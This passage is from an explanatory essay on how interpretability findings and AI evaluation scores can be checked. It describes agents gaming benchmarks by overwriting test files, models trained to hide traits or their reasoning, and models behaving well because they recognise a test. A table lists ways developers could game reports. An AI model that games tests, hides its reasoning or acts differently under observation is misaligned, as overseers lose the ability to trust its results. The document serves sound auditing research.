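Label scores measure only correlation. To find out whether a network uses a feature, researchers rely on activation patching, which replaces activations with those from another input.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how patching values from one run of a network into another can mislead, using a network with three internal numbers. For an input x, the network sets them to x, 0 and x. Its output is twice the second number plus the third, which equals x. Only the third number carries the input to the output, because the first is never used and the second is always zero in normal use. Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1, but sets the sum of the first two numbers to its value from a run on 5, splitting the change equally between them. The internal numbers change from 1, 0, 1 to 3, 2, 1,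 and the output becomes 5. The researcher might wrongly conclude that the first two numbers normally carry the input to the output.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 when the model had to choose between the names Mary and John. Patching one trained direction within a component reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7 per cent, while patching the whole component increased it by 8 per cent. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that the same definition of an illusion would also classify reasonable explanations as illusions. They attributed the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their patches.

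*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) also traces much of the problem to training. Distributed alignment search, a popular method, learns which direction to patch, and its usual objective keeps rewarding a larger effect. In one small model classifying film reviews, patching the entire final state had exactly the same effect as switching the input, while patching one learned direction had three times that effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that the effects of perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole. If one part contributes 3 and the total is 1, the rest must contribute about −2, so a large effect can mean merely that the researcher left out parts with the opposite effect.

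When they changed the objective to aim for the effect of switching the input, most of the excess disappeared. They recommend always reporting the effect of patching the whole state alongside the learned one. In Kleywegt's terms, the size of the effect is a weak test when training has already increased it.

### Many explanations for one behaviour

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs was 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons, which was small enough for them to try every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that did the task perfectly on their own. These circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each of what their neurons computed, for a total of 45,543 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another.

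Larger networks had more explanations, but networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which learn many tasks. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) also found that the same general algorithm tends to recur in language models of different sizes, although different components may carry it out. The list of components is less stable, and *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing the examples used to find a circuit with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit.

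Crystallographers can use the handedness of amino acids to choose between mirror-image solutions, but interpretability researchers have no comparable fact for choosing between explanations. Some argue that several explanations are acceptable if they all predict what the network will do, but explanations that agree on the tested inputs may disagree on others.

### Findings that others revised

Three teams have explained how small networks learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as the ways of rearranging five objects. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) concluded that the networks represent each element as a matrix and multiply the matrices. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) used an identical set-up and saw the same patterns in the weights, but in its account the networks seemed to count how many cosets, or blocks of related elements, two elements had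 in common.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) then argued that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but not how the neurons work together. It tested its own explanation by using it to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy for each of 100 networks, and the explanation did not hold for some of them either. These revisions were possible because anyone could retrain the networks. Each team disputed the interpretation, much as crystallographers reinterpret one another's density maps.

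A replication can also confirm a paper's main result but undermine its explanation. Leo Gao and colleagues proposed training language models with mostly zero weights, then pruning them to reveal small circuits. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* confirmed that such models usually have smaller circuits than ordinary ones. But it also replaced the pronoun task with a nonsense task, where the right answer was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning still found a circuit with over 95 per cent accuracy, using about 30 components, compared with about 10 for the real task.

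The author also pruned a model 100 times on sentences about two people of opposite genders, where the model had to choose the pronoun for the first. The resulting circuit did well in 77 runs. On sentences about two people of the same gender, the full model was right 81 per cent of the time, but many of the circuits almost always failed. They had presumably picked the pronoun for the gender opposite to the second person's, which works only when the two genders differ.

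Other replications have had mixed or negative results. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* found sensible features for comparing numbers in GPT-2, but the mechanism differed in places from the one an earlier team described. *emergent introspection does not replicate on llama 3 1 405b* tried to repeat a finding that models can identify a concept injected into their activations. It varied the layer and strength of the injection and found no case that met the original definition. The original finding may still be correct for the models first tested.

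### Planting the answer

Hopkins and colleagues invented data for a scorpion toxin so that they would know the correct structure. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) did something similar to study misleading patches, adding hidden pathways to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways do nothing on the ordinary test prompts, but can supply the answer when an intervention pushes the network into an unusual state. Liu and Chen could tell which patches had depended on the pathways by switching them off.

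On a pronoun task, 81 to 100 per cent of the successes from distributed alignment search came mainly through the pathways when single neurons left their normal range as the pathways fired. Two common measures of how far patched activations lie from normal ones did not reveal this, scoring only 0.21 to 0.46 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Liu and Chen's test, which confines later neurons to their normal range and measures how much of the effect disappears, scored 0.82 to 1.00 on these pathways. It scored only 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models when every neuron stayed within its range and only their combination was unusual.

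They also ran the test on unmodified models. At most 0.8 per cent of successful patches in GPT-2 and Pythia appeared suspect. In Qwen2.5-7B the figure was about 30 per cent on a grammar task, but only when they barred the search from using the most likely directions. These results support Wu and colleagues' doubts about how common the problem is, at least in the older models, but the low figures do not rule out the kinds of pathway that the test handles badly.

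### Benchmarks

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, introduced in *MIB* (2025), has public leaderboards and a private test set. One track scores how well circuits of various sizes reproduce a model's behaviour. The other changes a concept at the location a method identifies and scores whether the behaviour changes as expected. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods improved the circuits, and that more flexible, non-linear methods located concepts much better.

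The private test set prevents entrants from tuning to the answers, but a wrong explanation can still score highly. Méloux and colleagues' 85 circuits would all have reproduced the behaviour perfectly. Liu and Chen cite a proof that a sufficiently flexible method can match any network to any algorithm, so some of the gains from non-linear methods may come from their flexibility. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns that using experts' published explanations as an answer key also has problems. For example, an agent judged against the first account of the group networks would have lost marks for finding the second.

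Researchers can instead measure whether features are useful. *AxBench* (2025) found that simple methods beat sparse autoencoders at steering, in which a researcher turns up a feature to make the model write about a concept. In *Steering LLMs?* (2026), Jørgensen and Hansen thought this was partly because of the features' labels. They relabelled features by matching them to tags that users had put on online forum posts. Steering then worked nearly as well as LoRA, a light form of retraining, but less well than asking the model to mention the concept.

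The labels account for only part of the improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best-matched features and chose a steering strength for each, whereas AxBench had used one strength for all. Even with the old labels, their selected features steered better than random ones.

### Models with a hidden trait

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden traits, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and was then trained not to admit it. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

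| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answers for it | 51.6% |
| Steering its activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Only the last of these tools works on the model's internals. On the easiest models, interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. Autoencoders, for example, helped the agent find one model's scepticism about AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts instead of 1, though it succeeded in 14 or 15 with three other tools. On the hardest models, which had learned their trait from examples and had stronger training against confessing, no tool of any kind added more than about two percentage points.

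Sheshadri and colleagues caution that training a model on one narrow trait can leave traces that are unusually easy to find. A trait that emerged during ordinary training might be more diffuse and harder to detect. The answer key may also be incomplete, because Llama may have had undesirable habits before this training, and an agent that reported one would get no credit. On the other hand, the agent often used its tools poorly, so a more capable one might do better with the same tools.

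### Held-out predictions without bond lengths

An explanation of a network implies what will happen when someone changes a particular component. If researchers record that prediction before making the change, and have not used similar changes to build the explanation, the result is a strong test, comparable to R-free. Researchers still need to hold out cases where a wrong explanation would give a different answer from the right one. Sentences about people of the same gender exposed the faulty pronoun circuits for this reason, and more sentences about people of opposite genders would not have done so.

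Crystallographers can check a structure model against standard bond lengths. Interpretability researchers have no agreed figures for how large a circuit should be or how strongly a genuine feature should affect the output. They can use random networks to set a score that a real finding should beat, but not to determine what a normal value is.

The algorithms that recur in language models of different sizes might eventually supply such a standard. Software could then flag a circuit that lacked the usual types of component. But some networks may really work in an unusual way, just as the twisted amino acid in annexin seems to be real. To set the standard, researchers would need a large collection of explanations they had good reason to trust, like the small-molecule crystal structures that chemists had.

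## What an automatic report on an AI evaluation could check

Software could check far more of an AI test score than of an interpretability claim, because a test usually has an answer key and saved outputs. Suppose an outside evaluator deposits a record for an AI model tested as an agent on 500 tasks. A language model graded its answers and passed 410, a score of 82 per cent. A separate safety test put the agent in 300 situations designed to elicit harmful behaviour, and it caused no harm in any of them. The deposit includes the tasks, the harness and every transcript, but the evaluator left two settings blank.

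A one-page quality report on this invented record might look like the table below. The last column shows whether outsiders could fill in each line from the deposit alone, would also need to run the AI model, or could not fill it in at all.

| Line | Result | Kind of check | Computable from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings | 8 of 10 given | format | deposit |
| Score recalculated from saved marks | 82% | data | deposit |
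| Standard error | 1.7 points | data | deposit |
| Score of an agent that does nothing | 0% | plausibility | deposit |
| Passes earned by shortcuts | 12 of 100 read; corrected score 72% | data | deposit |
| Grader's agreement with people | accepts 95% of right answers, rejects 80% of wrong ones | data | deposit |
| Duplicate tasks | none found | cross-record | deposit |
| Other runs of the same AI model | 79% in another record | cross-record | deposit |
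| Harmful acts | 0 of 300; true rate could be 1% | data | deposit |
| Ability to recite the tasks from memory | not tested | plausibility | AI model |
| Score in a fresh run | not tested | replication | AI model |
| Points gained by training on the tasks | unknown | none | not computable |
| Behaviour outside tests | unknown | none | not computable |

The lines on shortcuts and grading also need people to read some of the transcripts.

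### Settings and tasks

An automatic report could easily count blank fields, which limit what the rest of the page can show. Calculating a standard error, for example, requires the number of items a score is based on. Batzner and colleagues found that contributors to the Every Eval Ever repository gave that number in only 30 per cent of records, when each format is weighted equally.

A do-nothing agent tests the benchmark itself, and takes almost no compute because it needs no AI model. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tried one on TAU-bench Airline. In 38 per cent of the tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent passes if it leaves the database unchanged. The do-nothing agent, which returned empty answers, passed all of these tasks and beat an agent built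 on GPT-4o. But a do-nothing agent would not reveal every fault. In SWE-Lancer, a coding benchmark, an agent could score 100 per cent without solving anything by overwriting the test files.

Zhu and colleagues based the Agentic Benchmark Checklist on such faults. It covers whether the tasks require the skill in question, whether a pass really means success, and whether the benchmark's makers report its limits. Of ten popular benchmarks, seven had faults in their tasks, seven in their scoring and all ten in their reporting. Some researchers now apply the checklist to their own work. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) does so in an appendix and names the lack of a human baseline as its main gap.

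Other groups have automated parts of this review. The auditing agent in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) examined 168 benchmarks and found more faults when it could read logs of runs as well as the benchmark files. The agent in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) grades each fault from "low", a minor edge case, to "critical", a task that no agent could complete. These grades resemble checkCIF's alert levels for small-molecule crystals.

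### The margin of error

For a test marked pass or fail, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error as

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.82 × 0.18/500) = 0.017

where p is the score and n the number of tasks. The 95 per cent range extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 78.6 to 85.4 per cent. It allows for luck in the choice of tasks and in the agent's attempts, but not for faulty tasks or bad grading.

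The formula assumes that the tasks are independent. If the 500 tasks were 100 tasks in five versions each, and the agent always passed or failed all five together, n would be 100 and the standard error 3.8 points. Miller found a real case in MGSM, a mathematics test whose 2,500 questions are 250 questions in ten languages. Allowing for the overlap raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, the standard error tripled.

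Evaluators can use existing software for this. Inspect, the British harness, calculates the basic figure, and *evalci* (2026) describes a free library that also handles related questions. *evalci* reanalysed a public comparison of several AI models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models on the leaderboard were not statistically significant.

### Correcting for shortcuts

To check the score against the transcripts, suppose people read 100 of the 410 passes, chosen at random, and find that the agent took a shortcut in 12. The other 88 per cent were earned, so the corrected score is 0.82 × 0.88, or 72 per cent. Its standard error combines the uncertainty in both numbers:

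√((0.88 × 0.017)² + (0.82 × 0.032)²) = 0.031

The 95 per cent range is therefore about 66 to 78 per cent. Most of the uncertainty comes from the small sample, and reading all 410 passes would reduce the standard error to 2.0 points. Checking passes can only lower the score, so someone should read failures too. If people read 45 of the 90 failures and found five correct answers marked wrong, the estimate would rise by 2 points.

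Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist* already requires something similar. Anyone adding a test to this public collection must supply an analysis of the transcripts for each AI model, which they may limit to 100 random samples.

The count also depends on what readers call a shortcut. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) covers 3,810 passing attempts and separates cheating from other unearned passes. It counts an attempt as cheating only if the transcript shows a way round the test, an intention to use it and a connection to the grade. *OWE-Bench* (2026) relies on the agent's commands, because AI models differ in how much of their reasoning they reveal. Language models read every attempt, and people checked each finding that counted. The published audit gives the attempt and step number, and lists 11 borderline cases that the auditors did not count, so anyone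 who disagrees can recalculate the total.

Reading every evaluation log by hand is often impractical. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, considered it infeasible for its own evaluations and used AI reviewers to search for cheating. UK AISI, the institute behind Inspect, documents how to run this kind of AI scanner on old logs, so an archive could scan records years after they were deposited. The scanning software, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, can also compare a scanner's verdicts with human labels.

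*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* recommends that people also read some transcripts the scanner did not flag. Suppose a scanner flags 60 of the 410 passes, and people confirm that 45 of them used a shortcut. They then read 50 of the other 350 and find one more shortcut, which suggests about seven among the 350. Subtracting the estimated total of 52 from the passes gives a corrected score of 71.6 per cent. The standard error is roughly 2.4 points instead of 3.1, although people have read only ten more transcripts.

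### Checking the grader

The AI grader may also have misjudged some answers. Suppose people mark 200 answers that the same AI model gave in practice runs. The grader accepted 152 of the 160 right answers (95 per cent) and rejected 32 of the 40 wrong ones (80 per cent). Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct the score with a formula from medical testing:

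corrected score = (p + r − 1)/(a + r − 1) = (0.82 + 0.80 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.827

Here a is the share of right answers the grader accepts, and r is the share of wrong answers it rejects. The two kinds of mistake almost cancel out, but the standard error doubles to about 3.3 points. This correction may overlap with the one for shortcuts, because an agent that takes a shortcut can also give a wrong answer that the grader accepts. Readers should therefore record separately whether each answer was right and how the agent reached it.

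An archive might be tempted to measure each grader once and reuse the result. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows why this is risky. Consider two invented AI models:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| True score | 80% | 76% |
| Right answers the grader accepts | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong answers the grader rejects | 70% | 50% |
| Raw score | 78.0% | 80.4% |
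| Corrected with the first model's figures | 80% | 84% |

The second model writes more convincing wrong answers, so the grader wrongly ranks it first, and the borrowed correction widens its lead. Fiedler found a similar reversal with real AI models on biology questions. On an index of accuracy (a + r − 1) where zero is no better than chance, one grader scored 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. The quality report should therefore give the grader's accuracy for each AI model it marked.

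### Contamination and other runs

Software can compare the 500 tasks with one another and with tasks elsewhere in the archive. It can also search transcripts for answers an agent looked up during the test. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) cites PaperBench, where an AI judge searches the logs for forbidden web addresses and flags any attempt whose logs contain them for possible disqualification.

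What an AI model learned in training leaves no such trace. An auditor with access to the model can ask it to reproduce the tasks, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified, but a model that cannot reproduce a task may still have been trained on it. Measuring how many points the training added to the score would require a version of the model that had never seen the tasks, which a deposit cannot supply.

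An automatic report could also compare a score with those from other runs of the same AI model. In the invented example, another record shows a score of 79 per cent on the same tasks. With only the two totals, the standard error of the 3-point gap is 2.5 points, so chance could easily explain it. With item-level files, software can compare the runs task by task. If 35 tasks passed only in the first run and 20 only in the second, the standard error falls to 1.5 points. The gap is then just larger than chance would usually produce, which is a reason to compare the two runs' settings.

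A small gap can arise from variation between runs, so it is not a sign of misconduct. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that an agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) tested agents with different combinations of parts on scientific tasks. The choice of parts explained only 39.4 per cent of the variation in results when failed runs were included. Averaging five runs of each combination would raise that share to about 76 per cent, by the standard formula for repeated measurements.

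### When nothing harmful happens

If the true rate of harmful acts is h, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − h)ⁿ. For 300 runs and a rate of 1 per cent, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 per cent. Seeing none in 300 runs therefore rules out rates above about 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, but not lower rates. Doctors use the same calculation for complications they have not yet seen, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives 3/n as a shortcut for the upper limit.

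Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this to AI safety tests. An evaluator would need 2,995 clean runs to rule out a harm rate of 0.1 per cent, and about 30,000 for 0.01 per cent. A clean result is still useful evidence about common harms. 300 clean runs are 4.5 times as likely if the true rate is 0.5 per cent as if it is 1 per cent. But they are only 1.2 times as likely at 0.05 per cent as at 0.1 per cent, so they barely help distinguish those two rates.

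The runs must also be independent. If the evaluator had run 30 situations ten times each, and the agent always did the same thing in each situation, there would be only 30 independent results and the limit would be nearly 10 per cent. Similarly, a hundred prompts count as one trial if the tester adapts each prompt to the last reply.

Kaur points to the report on Anthropic's Claude 2, a model that gave harmful answers to four of 328 prompts. The company sampled five answers to each prompt but did not say how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, so readers could not work out the rate per answer. In nine such documents from developers, Kaur found only one result with both an exact count of harmful cases and an exact total.

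The limit is also valid only if the test could have exposed a dangerous model. Kaur recommends first trying the test on a reference model known to have the dangerous ability. If the test rarely catches that model, a clean result on another model is weak evidence that it lacks the ability. Neither the limit nor this check accounts for a model that behaves well because it recognises the test.

### Why percentiles transfer poorly

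The Protein Data Bank's reports compare each structure with at least 1,000 others at similar resolution. AI results have no single number like resolution that can be used to identify comparable records. The number of tasks affects the margin of error, but two tests with the same number of tasks may not be equally hard or use comparable scaffolds.

Estimates of question difficulty could help a little. Batzner and colleagues used right and wrong answers in three datasets to estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty. Questions from Wordle Arena, a word game, were generally harder than those from GPQA Diamond, and their difficulty varied more. But a hard question can have a wrong answer key, so difficulty does not show which records deserve equal trust.

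Restricting the comparison to one benchmark would leave too few records. In May 2026, Every Eval Ever averaged only about 90 to 100 results per benchmark, and separating them by scaffold or settings would leave even fewer in each group. The results also covered AI developers unevenly, as five companies made 23 of the 24 most frequently tested models.

That group changes quickly too. Suppose a score of 82 per cent is higher than 90 of 100 recorded scores in January. If 60 higher scores are added by June, it is higher than 90 of 160, and its percentile falls from 90 to 56. The protein structure from 1990 took almost thirty years to fall from the 69th percentile to the 36th.

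A percentile for the score would also be a poor measure of the evaluation's quality, because a high benchmark score may come from an excellent AI model, an easy test or careless grading. A protein structure's percentiles, in contrast, describe how well the crystallographers did their work. Ranking records by their share of unearned passes or missing settings would be more informative, as would printing the scores of a few named AI models on the same tasks, with dates.

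### How a developer could game the report

Crystallographers can delete awkward amino acids to improve their percentiles, and a developer depositing its own results would have similar opportunities.

| Line | How to game it | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | enter false values | weak |
| Recalculated score and standard error | deposit only the best of several runs | weak |
| Do-nothing agent | remove the tasks it passes | strong, because this improves the test |
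| Shortcuts | edit transcripts, or train the model to hide its reasons | moderate |
| Grader's agreement with people | have people mark only easy answers | strong if the archive picks the answers |
| Duplicate tasks | reword them | moderate |
| Other runs | rename the AI model so that records do not match | strong once outsiders deposit their own runs |
| Harmful acts | choose mild situations | weak without a reference model |
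| Reciting tasks | train the model not to recite | weak |
| Fresh run | give the auditor a better version of the model | moderate |

Depositing only the best run is tempting because every number in the deposit would be genuine. Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores typically varied by at least 1.5 points around their average, even at a temperature of zero. With that much variation, the best of five runs would be 1.7 points too high on average, which is as large as the standard error. Kaur recommends that evaluators register their plans in advance. An archive that issued a record number before the first run could then ask the evaluators about the four runs they left out.

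Some developers check their own transcripts. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Poolside removed leaked solutions from the benchmarks it used, then searched its own runs for cheating and found no significant amount. For outsiders to rely on such a result, the archive should choose which transcripts to reread, and only once the developer can no longer change the deposited files. If a developer had doctored ten of the 410 passing transcripts, a random sample of 100 would have a 94 per cent chance of including at least one, though the reader would still have to notice the changes. Judging agents by their commands, as in OWE-Bench, also reduces the benefit of training an AI model not to mention its shortcuts.

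A developer that invented the whole record could make its settings, scores and transcripts agree with one another, just as Murthy's computed measurements agreed with his structures. Unless the developer made a careless mistake, someone else would have to run the AI model to detect the fabrication.
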